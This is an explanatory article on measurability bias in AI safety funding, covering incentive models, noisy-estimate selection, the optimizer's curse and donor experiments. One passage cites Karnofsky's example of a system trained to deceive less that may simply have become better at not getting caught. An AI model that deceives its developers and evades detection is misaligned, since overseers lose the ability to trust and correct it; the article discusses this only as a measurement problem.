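# Measurability bias in AI safety funding

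## What measurability bias is and how it could enter AI safety funding

Measurability bias is the error of giving work more or less money than its expected value warrants because its results are easy or hard to measure. Critics usually allege that funders give too much to work whose results they can count. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, they suspect that donors favour projects with countable outputs, such as trainees, papers, video views or mentions in policy documents, and leave too little money for conceptual research, relationship-building and groundwork for later projects.

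A hypothetical foundation has $300,000 left in its budget and two applications to choose between. One comes from an AI safety training course that reported 40 graduates last year and expects 40 more. The other comes from two researchers in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. They want two years to define what it would mean for a system to accept correction once it is capable enough to avoid it, a problem that people in the field mention constantly but nobody has stated precisely. The foundation picks the course, which would cost $7,500 per graduate. The researchers could not offer a comparable figure, because their work might produce a definition that a dozen other groups build on or a memo explaining why the question was confused.

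That choice alone is not evidence of bias, because the course may well be the better grant. The choice was biased only if the two-year project had the higher expected value, given what the foundation could have known, and the foundation passed it over because that value wasn't quantified. The opposite mistake also fits the definition. A funder tired of metrics could overpay for deep-sounding work precisely because nobody can check it.

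### From output to impact

Evaluators divide a project's results into stages. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a standard reference in foreign aid, defines outputs as the products and services that result from a project, including new skills and knowledge. Outcomes are the short- and medium-term effects of those outputs. AI safety donors tend to use "impact" to mean the final good done, which for them is a lower risk of catastrophe. For the invented course, the 40 graduates are an output, the graduates who go on to do safety research are an outcome, and any resulting fall in risk is the impact.

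The glossary adds that a team controls its outputs and that they can be attributed to it. That is why grant reports are full of them. In *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, Jack Lewars describes a grantee that presented 20 policy recommendations as a success. When pressed, the grantee said that only 20% of them had gone into effect, even partially. The discussion under the post includes a case closer to a policy decision, in which an organisation reported that someone it had placed in government had written the memo on an AI safety decision that went to the US National Security Council. By then, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

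In the invented case, only the course's immediate output, the number of graduates, is easy to measure. Nobody knows how much 40 graduates lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, or what effect a good definition would have.

Malaria charities also count outputs, but this matters less for them. A charity that hands out bed nets can count the nets, and its staff will probably notice if malaria in the district falls sharply. More importantly, researchers have already done the slow work of measuring how interventions affect health. Claire Zabel made this point in a reply to Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*. She worked on AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy and, before that, at GiveWell, which evaluates mostly global health charities. One study that GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. With research like this, an evaluator can use the number of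 nets to calculate how many lives were saved.

AI safety has no such link and no agreed final measure. Trazzi had asked whether anyone published estimates of the form "$10 million to this organisation would cut extinction risk by 0.01 to 0.1%". Michael Dickens replied that someone could produce them, but only by making up numbers for highly uncertain inputs. Readers would dispute those inputs, and changing them would radically change the answer. Dickens still wanted more people to try. Zabel added that any comparison with GiveWell's charities depends on population ethics and on how many beings will exist in the far future, and that an organisation working with one political party can lose much of its expected value in an election.

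Funders also can't observe a small reduction in risk, because a world with a 10% chance of catastrophe looks the same to the people living in it as a world with a 9.99% chance. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, note that extinction is by definition unique and irreversible, so there are few or no past cases from which a funder could learn what prevents it. If no catastrophe comes, nobody can say which grants deserve the credit, or whether any do. Campos and Schiff contrast this with environmental philanthropy, where donors can look at water quality, wildlife diversity or carbon emissions. People in AI safety even disagree about whether a given effect is good or bad. Lewars concedes that if reasonable people differ on whether slowing AI development is good, no monitoring plan will settle the question.

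### Counterfactuals and proxies

The counterfactual impact of a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose that six of the 40 graduates take jobs in safety research and that four of the six would have done so anyway. The course has then added two researchers, so the relevant cost is $150,000 per added researcher, not $7,500 per graduate. The same reasoning can reduce the value attributed to a research grant. Campos and Schiff point out that if ten other teams are pursuing the same line of work as a grantee, one of them might have found the result anyway.

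Informed people also disagree completely about counterfactuals. Open Philanthropy gave a $30 million grant to OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or a little earlier, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over how seriously the company took safety. The two sides can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about the grant's effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

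A proxy is a quantity that someone measures in place of the one that matters. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests several for this field, including research papers, research insights, policy engagement and mentoring, each adjusted for quality. Funders hope that the proxy rises roughly as impact does. That may be good enough for comparing work of one kind. For example, a course whose graduates publish more good papers is probably the better course. But proxies stop working when a funder has to choose between different kinds of work. To decide how many hours of mentoring equal one research insight, the funder has to judge how much each lowers the risk, which is the quantity the proxy was supposed to replace.

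### Four ways to be hard to measure

People say "hard to measure" about quite different difficulties, and a project can have one of them without the rest.

Some results cannot be counted. A policy researcher may spend a year earning the trust of three officials, so that one of them calls the researcher before a draft rule goes out. The researcher can report the number of meetings, but that number would be the same if the meetings had earned no trust.

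Other results come late. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky compared safety research to studying human medicine with only laboratory mice, because the systems that worried him did not yet exist. AI systems at the time showed little of the deception he wanted to study, and researchers have more to work with now. But a method aimed at systems well beyond the current ones still can't be properly tested until after the grant has ended. A bill can also take years to pass, and a law takes longer to have effects.

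Preparatory work, such as framing a problem, scoping a research agenda or building relationships, is especially hard to measure early because its value depends on later work by others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others published in 2016, is a fairly clear example because it set out research problems for other people to solve. A funder counting publications that year would have recorded it as one paper, but Campos and Schiff count it among the work that brought AI safety into mainstream academia.

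Credit may also be impossible to divide, even when the result is public and dated. Suppose a state passes an AI safety law after five organisations have lobbied for it. Each can truthfully report that it worked on a successful bill, and a donor who adds up the five reports will count the law five times. Lewars, drawing on the Berlin think tank Future Matters, notes that an organisation that publicly claims credit can damage the relationships that got it the result. The more effective lobbyist may therefore claim less in its report. Groups that do preparatory work can also go unrecognised, because whoever finishes the job tends to get the credit.

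Finally, outsiders may be unable to tell good work from bad. The hypothetical two-year project could produce a 30-page argument on time, but perhaps only a few dozen people, some of them friends of the applicants, could judge whether it was deep or muddled. Early AI safety funders faced this problem with nearly every applicant because, as Campos and Schiff recount, the field had no specialised curriculum, university programmes or credentials.

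A number does not necessarily help people judge the quality of work. Karnofsky imagines developers who change how they train a system and then catch it deceiving them less often. The change may have made the system more honest or better at not getting caught. The developers can count this result, get it quickly and clearly attribute it to their change, but they still don't know which of the two happened.

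It is unclear how much of this is unavoidable. Lewars reports a Future Matters finding that 13 of 22 major donors who give from their earnings could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. Future Matters blames poor legibility: outsiders find the work hard to understand and assess. Lewars goes further and calls illegibility a choice that donors make by not asking the right questions before they pay. He has a point, since even the two researchers in the invented case could set a target of three outside groups using their definition within 18 months and estimate the probability of meeting it. But Lewars also grants that evaluating the impact of policy work is extremely difficult. Donors can use his targets to check whether a project is doing what it set out to do, but the targets are much less useful for judging whether that was worth doing.

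### The streetlight

People usually illustrate measurability bias with a joke. Garson O'Toole (2013), in a mailing-list post headed *Joke*, traced it to the *Boston Herald* of May 24, 1924, where a police officer finds a man on his hands and knees around midnight. The man has lost a $2 bill on Atlantic Avenue but is searching somewhere else because the light is better. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into social science in 1964 as "the principle of the drunkard's search". Most people now call it the streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easy to look instead of where the thing is likely to be.

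Scholars use the phrase for two different mistakes. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) applies it to researchers who only think to measure what is easiest or most obvious. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, apply it to people who put their effort where data already exist and neglect other areas that there are theoretical or practical reasons to explore. A funder could make the first mistake without the second by measuring only what is easiest but not relying on those measurements when choosing what to fund.

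The man in the joke also knows where he dropped the money, whereas AI safety funders cannot assume they know which research will solve the problem. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) observes that someone who does not know where the wallet fell is right to start under the lamp, as long as they are prepared to try the dark alley later. A commenter under *Talent needs in technical AI safety* warned newcomers that mainstream alignment research, with its better funding and feedback, is "inevitably streetlighting" compared with theory. Another commenter only half agreed, because they thought some of the mainstream work was close to the hard part of the problem. The two disagree about which research is most likely to solve the problem, and better measurement of either kind would not obviously resolve that.

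### Three claims that travel together

Complaints about measurability bias usually bundle three claims:

- Estimates of impact leave out value that is hard to measure.
- The omission moves money towards measurable work.
- The movement makes the portfolio worse, so that the same budget buys less safety.

A reader can accept one of these three claims and doubt the next. Each needs a different kind of evidence, and the sections below test them all.

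Readers can mostly tell whether an estimate leaves things out by checking which effects it counts, which it sets to zero, and which it never mentions. Omissions can bias an estimate in either direction, because harm can be as hard to measure as benefit. Campos and Schiff describe how Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that supports the AI safety community, closed one of its core programmes over serious doubt about whether it had done good or harm, given its opportunities to speed up AI progress. In the invented example, a graduate who goes on to make AI systems more powerful still counts as one of the 40.

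Showing that measurability bias affects where money goes requires evidence from funding decisions. An experimenter could offer funders the same project with and without a numerical estimate, and an analyst could check grant records for a tilt towards measurable work. An estimate with many gaps does no harm if a foundation reads it sceptically, and AI safety funders differ in how much they use such estimates. Funding could also drift towards measurable work without any estimates. John Wentworth suggests in *The Field of AI Alignment* that researchers with tangible outputs keep going and keep getting funded, whether or not their work bears on humanity's survival. Formal models can predict when such drift should occur, but not how often it does.

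The claim of harm is the hardest to establish, since it depends on what the rejected projects would have achieved. A tilt towards measurable work might even improve a portfolio. Measurement lets a funder notice failure and stop paying for it, and it gives some protection against favouring well-connected applicants. Hoelzemann and colleagues find that the damage depends on which option the data describe. Data about a good but second-rate option can hold back discovery, while data about the best option helps. To know which case applies to AI safety, a funder would need the eventual results of both the measurable work and the work that is harder to measure. Few of those results are available yet, so much of the evidence on harm has to come from fields where results have had more time to appear.

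## Models of how measurement shifts money

Measurement can affect what grantees do with their time, which researchers stay in the field and which applications a funder accepts. Economists and AI safety researchers have described each of these effects, some in equations and some in stories. The effects don't all favour measurable work. For example, a funder that ranks applications by estimated value and takes the estimates at face value will tend to give too much money to the work it understands least.

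### Grantees adapt

Holmstrom and Milgrom introduced a standard economic model of someone who does two jobs for an employer who can measure only one in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They had in mind a debate at the time about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and drop whatever the tests missed, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

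A hypothetical policy researcher divides her week between writing papers, which her funder counts, and getting to know officials, which it cannot usefully count. She enjoys both, and on a grant with no conditions she spends two days on each. Each extra day of writing takes away half a day with officials. When the funder hints that it will renew her grant if she publishes more, she moves to four days of writing and one with officials, and her output of papers doubles. If a day with officials does three units of good and a day of writing does one, the good she does each week falls from eight units to seven, but the funder sees only the extra papers.

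Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate of reward, α, for the measured task. With m for the measured task and u for the unmeasured one, it is:

α = (Bₘ − Bᵤ × Cₘᵤ/Cᵤᵤ) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (Cₘₘ − Cₘᵤ²/Cᵤᵤ))

Bₘ and Bᵤ are the good that a little more work on each task would do. The C terms describe how the tasks compete for the researcher's energy. Each extra day of measured work displaces Cₘᵤ/Cᵤᵤ days of unmeasured work, which is half a day here. In the denominator, σ² is the variance of the measurement error and r is how much the researcher dislikes risk.

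For the policy researcher, the numerator is 1 − 3 × ½ = −½, so in theory the funder should fine her for each paper. She could avoid the fine by withholding her papers, so the sensible reward is zero. Measurement error appears only in the denominator, so the reward should stay at zero even if the funder could count her papers perfectly.

The shift toward papers is greater if a day's work takes the same effort whichever task she spends it on. She then spends all her time on papers if they earn any reward at all, because meetings earn nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that flat pay is better than any bonus proportional to measured output when the job is worthless without its unmeasured part. Their proof assumes that people do some work for its own sake, and that they divide it as their employer asks when they have no financial reason to do otherwise.

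The part of their paper closest to preparatory work concerns a worker who also builds a lasting asset that nobody can price, such as customers' goodwill. If the employer owns the asset, the employer should again pay a flat wage. If the worker owns it, strong rewards for current output do less damage, because the worker already has a reason to look after the asset. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence for this from electronics firms, which tended to use their own salespeople instead of outside agents where individual sales were hard to measure. A ministry's trust or a clearly framed research problem fits neither arrangement well, because much of the benefit goes to later groups.

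AI safety grants are not piece rates, though, and a two-year grant without conditions is close to the optimal contract in the model. The pressure comes from renewal, and its strength depends on what grantees expect the funder to look at. Funders also have a good reason to look at outputs. Gross and Bergstrom point out in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024) that a project may fail because the researcher took a risk or because the researcher did too little work, so a funder who forgives every failure protects researchers who did too little work along with those who took risks.

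### Researchers stay or leave

A field can also shift toward measurable research without anyone changing how they work, if some people keep getting grants and others stop. John Wentworth described this in December 2024, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, using two imaginary researchers who are new computer science graduates. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot easily check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. In another version she carries on until her funders notice that she has no outputs and stop paying. Bob has some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he keeps going and his funders keep funding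 him.

Funding can shift toward easier problems even if nobody prefers them, and the effect compounds. Suppose a funder starts with 125 researchers on hard problems and 125 on easy ones, and each year renews only those who have something tangible to show. If 20% of the researchers on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones do, 25 on hard problems and 100 on easy ones remain after one year, 5 and 80 after two, and 1 and 64 after three.

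*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates laboratories that either play safe or take risks. Given enough time, every simulated community ends up with only one type. Risk-taking labs win more often when a risky success earns more credit, so selection can favour difficult work if its rare successes earn enough credit. They win less often when risky projects have trouble getting support or being published. The paper also raises the question of how anyone who wants to increase the reward would identify high-risk, high-reward work.

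AI may speed up this process. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) argues that automation lets researchers adapt faster to whatever evaluators reward. It focuses less on bad individual papers than on the questions and methods that a research community keeps supporting.

Wentworth believes that most of the field has chosen easier problems, as Bob did, but he grants that under this model those could be the right ones. Alice's exit isn't obviously a loss either. She was right that she was making no progress, and another year of funding might not have changed that. The harm arises if the problem matters and somebody else, or Alice with three more years, could have made progress on it. Funders can't distinguish that case from an impossible or confused problem by counting outputs.

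Wentworth also doubts that selection explains everything. He describes another researcher, Carol, who glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She does this before any funder has looked at her work, so changing how funders judge outputs might not help her much.

### Funders choose between noisy estimates

Now suppose that grantees don't adapt and nobody drops out. A funder has 100 applications for training projects and 100 for conceptual projects, all asking for the same amount. In both groups, true value is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. The funder's bar is 15, because it could get 15 units of value for the same money elsewhere. That is one standard deviation above the mean, so about 16% of the projects in each group have a true value above the bar.

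The funder sees only an estimate of each project's value, X = V + e, where V is the true value and e is an error that averages zero. The error's standard deviation, s, is 2 for training projects and 10 for conceptual ones. Estimates for conceptual projects are therefore much less reliable, but no more optimistic on average.

If the funder takes the estimates at face value and funds everything above 15, the share it funds is:

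P(X > 15) = 1 − Φ(5 ÷ √(25 + s²))

Φ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below the number in brackets. The formula gives about 18% for training projects and 33% for conceptual ones. The funder backs nearly twice as many conceptual projects, although they are no better, because large errors push many ordinary ones over the bar.

The funded conceptual projects have a higher average estimated value than the funded training projects (22.3 against 17.9) but a lower average true value (12.5 against 16.8). Their average true value is also below the funding bar. Only about 29% of the funded conceptual projects were worth funding, compared with 73% of the funded training projects.

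A careful funder would pull each estimate back towards the average for its kind, and pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. This is a Bayesian adjustment, which combines what the funder believed beforehand (its prior) with the new evidence:

adjusted value = 10 + k × (X − 10), where k = 25 ÷ (25 + s²)

The weight k comes to 0.86 for training projects and 0.2 for conceptual ones. A conceptual project with a raw estimate of 20 therefore gets an adjusted value of 12. To reach an adjusted value of 15, a training project needs a raw estimate of 15.8 and a conceptual project needs 35. About 14% of training projects and about 1.3% of conceptual ones reach 15 after adjustment.

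| Funding rule | Training projects funded | Conceptual projects funded | Average true value of those funded (training / conceptual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value above 15 (if the funder could see it) | 16% | 16% | 17.6 / 17.6 |
| Raw estimate above 15 | 18% | 33% | 16.8 / 12.5 |
| Adjusted estimate above 15 | 14% | 1.3% | 17.4 / 15.8 |
| Adjusted estimate above 15, with unproven value scored as zero | 14% | 0% | 17.4 / none |

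The general result comes from *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020), whose motivating examples are hiring and university admissions. When a selector accepts fewer than half the candidates, ranking by raw estimates takes too many from the group with the noisier estimates, and the best possible selection takes fewer from that group than from the other. When the selector accepts more than half, both results reverse. For example, with a bar of 5 instead of 15, the careful funder would back 86% of the training projects and 99% of the conceptual ones.

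Emelianov and colleagues also show that a selector who doesn't know how noisy their estimates are would do better by accepting the same fraction of each group than by ranking everyone together. For the funder with the bar of 15, that would mean moving money away from conceptual work.

One problem with raw estimates is the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Projects reach the top of a ranking partly on merit and partly because they were overestimated. Whoever picks the top project should therefore expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates were right on average. For example, if three projects are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will average 0.85.

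*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes the problem as an over-optimistic estimate of what the chosen project will deliver, not necessarily a bad choice. When every estimate is equally noisy, the top-ranked project is still the best choice. The choice gets worse when some estimates are much noisier than others.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a donor choosing among 30 imaginary charities. The charities' true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million. Half were "grounded", with errors of 50 lives in their estimates, and half were "speculative", with errors of 200. When the donor picked the highest estimate, it belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time, and the choice between the best-looking speculative charity and the best-looking grounded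 one was wrong about 70% of the time. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. After a Bayesian adjustment, the donor chose a grounded charity 90% of the time and was right 75% of the time.

Noisy evaluation can attract money in real grant programmes too. Adda and Ottaviani (2024), in *Grantmaking, grading on a curve, and the paradox of relative evaluation*, studied a change in how the European Research Council divides its budget between fields. A one-standard-deviation increase in a field's evaluation noise raised its applications and its share of the budget by 0.4 standard deviations. Presumably weaker applicants find it more worthwhile to apply where reviewers make more mistakes. This mechanism differs from the one in the simulation, but it also shifts money towards work that is harder to judge.

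### When favouring measurable work is a mistake

In the worked example, the careful funder backs about eleven training projects for every conceptual one. It leaves nearly all the worthwhile conceptual projects unfunded, but it has made no error, because it cannot tell which conceptual projects are worthwhile. A lopsided list of grants is therefore weak evidence of bias.

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) used this kind of reasoning to defend preferring strong evidence that a project does a lot of good over weak evidence that it does far more. In one of its cases, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a value of X with an error as large as X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so the larger claim counts for less. This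 matters for AI safety, where an applicant can make almost any project look enormously valuable by multiplying a guess by the value of preventing extinction. But the result depends on a bell-shaped prior, which treats a project worth 100 times the usual amount as practically impossible.

Scoring unproven value as zero is an error, because a funder who doesn't know what a project is worth still has its best guess from before seeing the evidence, which is 10 in the example. The error does little harm there. Per 100 conceptual applications, the funder misses one or two grants that are barely above the bar and loses about one unit of value in total.

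The error matters much more if conceptual projects average 16 instead of 10, with everything else the same. The careful funder then backs about 67% of them. The funder who scores them as zero still backs none and loses about 148 units per 100 applications, roughly the value of ten grants that just meet the funding bar.

The spread of true values matters as much as their average. titotal notes that the adjustment depends on how large the errors are relative to the real differences between projects. If the true values of conceptual projects had a standard deviation of 25 around the original mean of 10, an error of 10 would be tolerable, and the careful funder would back about 41% of them. People who think a few conceptual breakthroughs are worth more than everything else in the field are in effect claiming a spread like this. Three funders could therefore correctly apply the same formula to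 estimates with the same error and support 1%, 41% or 67% of conceptual projects.

It is hard to say which of them would be right. GiveWell admits that it is unclear whether the average used for a charity should be that of similar charities, all charities, or all altruistic spending. Nobody has those figures. titotal adds that evaluators never observe the true spread of results or of their own errors, and that data good enough to reveal them usually exist only where uncertainty is already low. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares ways of correcting estimates for selected winners, found that one method does best when the options are similar and that others often do well when the options differ moderately. A funder would therefore have to know roughly how much projects differ before choosing a correction.

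Some estimation errors have little effect on how projects rank. If a funder is badly wrong about the chance of an AI catastrophe, it may misjudge all its AI safety projects by a similar proportion, which would leave their order almost unchanged. Replacing the estimates with gut feeling would not avoid errors, because gut feelings contain them too, as titotal points out.

A funder can also pay to reduce its uncertainty. In the original example, where conceptual projects average 10, suppose expert reviewers could cut the error on them from 10 to 2. The 100 conceptual applications would then yield about 33 units more than the same money could earn elsewhere, up from about one unit. The better information is therefore worth around 32 units, or slightly more than two grants. At $150,000 per grant, the funder should be willing to pay about $3,000 per application, which might buy a few days of a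 specialist's time. Paying $20,000 per application would not be worthwhile.

Funders may still buy too little information because others share the benefit. Hoelzemann and colleagues model people who choose projects over two rounds and see everyone's results after the first. In an example with invented numbers, ten people choose among ten projects, each with a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 20% chance of being worth 6 and a 10% chance of being worth 20. With no information at the start, they try different projects and earn an average of 3.2 each. In the second round they all switch to the best project found and earn about 15 each, which brings the two-round total to roughly 18 per person.

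If everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6, someone who sticks with it earns 12 over the two rounds. Someone who explores alone can expect 3.2 in the first round and 7.4 in the second, or 10.6 in total. So everyone sticks with the known project, and nobody looks for the one worth 20. Each person has chosen sensibly, yet each expects to earn 12 instead of 18. The same could happen to AI safety funders who can see one another's results, if training courses are a known, decent option and each funder would rather let someone else test the conceptual work.

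### Nothing to show at the reporting date

Preparatory work has a further problem, which would remain even if the funder's estimates were perfect. Suppose that two researchers write a paper framing an alignment problem. There is a 40% chance that another group takes it up, a 25% chance that this group then finds a usable method, and a 30% chance that a leading developer then adopts the method. Adoption would be worth 1,000 units. The expected value of the framing paper is:

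0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 30

That is twice the bar of 15. But if each step takes at least a year, none will have happened when the researchers report after 12 months. A funder who counts only impact achieved so far will give the project zero.

A useless framing paper would also score zero at that date. Since both good and bad projects were certain to score zero then, the score doesn't help the funder tell which kind this one is. The funder should still value the project at 30, and it would be a mistake to cut it off for lack of impact.

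Later reports can be informative. Suppose that half of all eventual take-up happens within two years. If nobody has used the framing by then, the chance that anyone ever will drops from 40% to 25%, and the project's expected value falls to about 19. If a group has taken it up, the expected value rises to 75. A funder who asks about the first step in the chain can learn something years before anyone can observe the last step. But if grants are renewed annually based on finished results, the researchers will have lost their grant before the two-year report.

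Funders also have a reason to wait. Once a usable method exists, the only remaining risk is whether it gets adopted. The chance of that is 30%, so funding the push for adoption has an expected value of 300 units. If the push succeeds, the funder can report all 1,000. Each funder would prefer to pay for this last step, but it is possible only if someone has already funded the framing.

### What the models leave open about real funders

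All the values, errors and probabilities in these examples are invented. Nobody has measured how large the errors are in estimates of the value of conceptual AI safety projects, or what such projects are worth on average. Depending on those two quantities, a careful funder should support almost none of the projects or most of them. The models also aren't evidence of which rule any particular funder follows. A foundation might use raw estimates in one programme and trusted advisers in another.

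The models also simplify how funders learn. titotal's simulated donor ranks the charities once, but a real funder can make a small grant, see what happens and then decide again. *Given the optimizer’s cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?* accuses titotal of stretching the model too far by blaming the optimizer's curse for most of today's concern about AI risk, a claim that would need far more evidence than a simple model can provide. It accepts that a single estimate for a speculative and unresearched risk may well be inflated.

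Grant records alone would not show whether a funder undervalues conceptual work, because a shortage of conceptual grants could also mean that people like Alice left before they could apply. Even with the applications, an outsider would struggle to tell good judgement from bias. In the original example, the careful funder makes one or two conceptual grants per 100 applications, and the funder who scores unproven value as zero makes none. But the careful funder would also make none, by chance, in about 28% of such rounds.

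## Experiments and surveys on valuing work that is hard to measure

Experimenters can test for measurability bias by changing only how easy something is to judge and seeing whether people choose differently. Most participants have been members of the public giving small or hypothetical sums. Two exercises asked people in AI safety to value work in their own field, but neither varied how measurable the work was.

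### One charity or two

In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) named evaluability bias, the tendency to weight a feature by how easy it is to judge, even when people would consider something else more important on reflection. They borrowed their method from an earlier study of two music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was in good condition, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, presumably because they didn't know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People who saw both offered more for the one with more entries.

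Caviola and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two invented charities instead of dictionaries. For every $1,000 it received, Charity A spent $600 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. Charity B spent $50 on administration and saved two lives. The researchers split 94 Americans into three groups. One group saw A, one saw B and one saw both, and all were asked how much of an imaginary $500 they would give.

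| Average donation | Charity A (60% overhead, 5 lives) | Charity B (5% overhead, 2 lives) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $156 | $254 |
| Seen side by side | $310 | $102 |

In a second study, with 201 people, three charities each saved five lives per $1,000 but had overheads of 5%, 30% and 90%. People who saw only one charity gave an average of $284, $192 and $117. A fourth charity, which had 5% overhead but saved only two lives, received $316, statistically indistinguishable from the $284 given to the five-life charity with the same overhead. So people judging a single charity responded strongly to its overhead but not detectably to the number of lives it saved.

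When people saw a charity that saved two lives next to one that saved five, they gave more to the one that saved five. This was true even when the five-life charity had 90% overhead ($241 to $161), although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Donations to the five-life charity still fell from $358 to $241 as its overhead rose from 5% to 90%. Caviola and colleagues think people value low overhead for its own sake, but they can't rule out that people read high overhead as a sign of waste or corruption.

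The reversal was weaker for environmental charities. Among 84 people, those who saw only one charity gave more if it had low overhead ($230 against $129). Those who saw both gave somewhat more to the one that cut more carbon dioxide ($240 against $181), but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

A final study, with 143 people, described the same charity in two ways. People gave $287 when the description said that the charity saved two lives, and $224 when it said two lives "out of every 10 who are at risk". The extra words let people compare the two lives with the number at risk, which doesn't affect how much good the money does.

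Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, ran a preregistered replication of the first study with 250 people in Britain. Half judged charities that saved people and half judged charities that saved animals. The reversal appeared again for the human charities. People who saw only one charity gave £79 if it had low overhead and £65 if it had high overhead, while people who saw both gave £35 to the low-overhead charity and £65 to the high-overhead one. The low-overhead charity's 22% advantage among people who saw only one charity was smaller than the 63% in the original study, and was significant only on a one-sided test. The pattern was the same but weaker for the animal charities.

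Donors neglected the number of lives saved because they didn't know whether five lives per $1,000 was good. A preference for whatever they can count doesn't explain this, since the charities described both features in numbers. An AI safety funder who reads that a course produced 40 graduates may likewise not know whether that is good, and may rely on something more familiar, such as the reputation of the university that hosts it.

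Putting the options side by side helped donors because both charities reported lives saved. It may not help a funder choose between a training course and conceptual research, which share no such unit.

### Putting one feature into numbers

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to the complaint about AI safety funding in *Does counting change what counts?* In 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants, they asked people to choose between options that were each better in one respect, and randomly varied which respect was expressed as a number. People chose an option more often when the respect in which it was better was the one expressed as a number, an effect the researchers call "quantification fixation".

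In one experiment, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance through the company and the other was more likely to stay. Some participants saw both likelihoods as percentages, some saw both in words, and the rest saw one of each. A key gave the percentage for each phrase, for example 95% for "almost certain", so everybody had the same information.

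| What participants saw as a number | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both likelihoods | 28% |
| Neither | 33% |
| Only the likelihood of advancing | 44% |
| Only the likelihood of staying | 22% |

The pattern held when people gave away $1 each of real money. The researchers asked 701 people, in person, which of two environmental charities should receive the dollar. One charity had a better score for accountability and finance, and the other had a better score for culture and community. Participants saw one type of score as a percentage and the other as a partly filled bar. When the finance score was shown as a percentage, 57% chose the charity with the better finance score, compared with 41% when the culture score was shown as a percentage. In a nationally representative sample of 602 Americans, the figures were 56% and 26%.

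In one of the experiments, participants hired an online worker and earned a bonus for each trivia question the worker got right. They chose using two earlier scores, one from a maths game and one from a game about angles. The maths score was the better predictor. Participants who saw the angles score as a number and the maths score as a bar hired worse workers and earned 6% less in bonuses.

Chang and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how easy numbers are to compare. When they replaced scores such as 75/100 with awkward equivalents such as 51/68, people no longer shifted towards the option with the better number. The effect was larger among people who said they were comfortable with numbers, but mathematical skill made no detectable difference. If this carries over to grantmaking, the grantmakers most comfortable with numerical estimates would be the most susceptible.

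Forcing people to think for ten seconds didn't remove the effect, and neither did replacing a single figure ($35) with a range ($25 to $45). The effect also appeared when people judged one option at a time, in a study Chang and colleagues describe in *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”*. They showed each of 1,000 people a single hotel. Among those shown the expensive, highly rated one, 72% were willing to book it when its rating was given as a number, but only 40% when its price was. For the cheap hotel, the presentation made no clear difference.

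These experiments isolate an error that no theory of good grantmaking would justify, because the number gave people no information that the words or the bar did not. In AI safety applications, by contrast, a funder who sees a figure for graduates and a vague paragraph about conceptual progress usually knows more about the graduates, and a Bayesian funder would rightly give the better evidence more weight. Professional grantmakers also spend longer deciding on a $300,000 grant than a passer-by spends on $1, although none of these experiments tested whether the extra time reduces the error.

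### Expert reviewers and novel proposals

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with the administrators of a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers, who had published an average of 101 papers each, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals. Reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it. They rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, and the average scores decided who won.

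To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. Going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points, slightly more than one standard deviation of the scores. This drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among less novel proposals, a bit more novelty raised the score.

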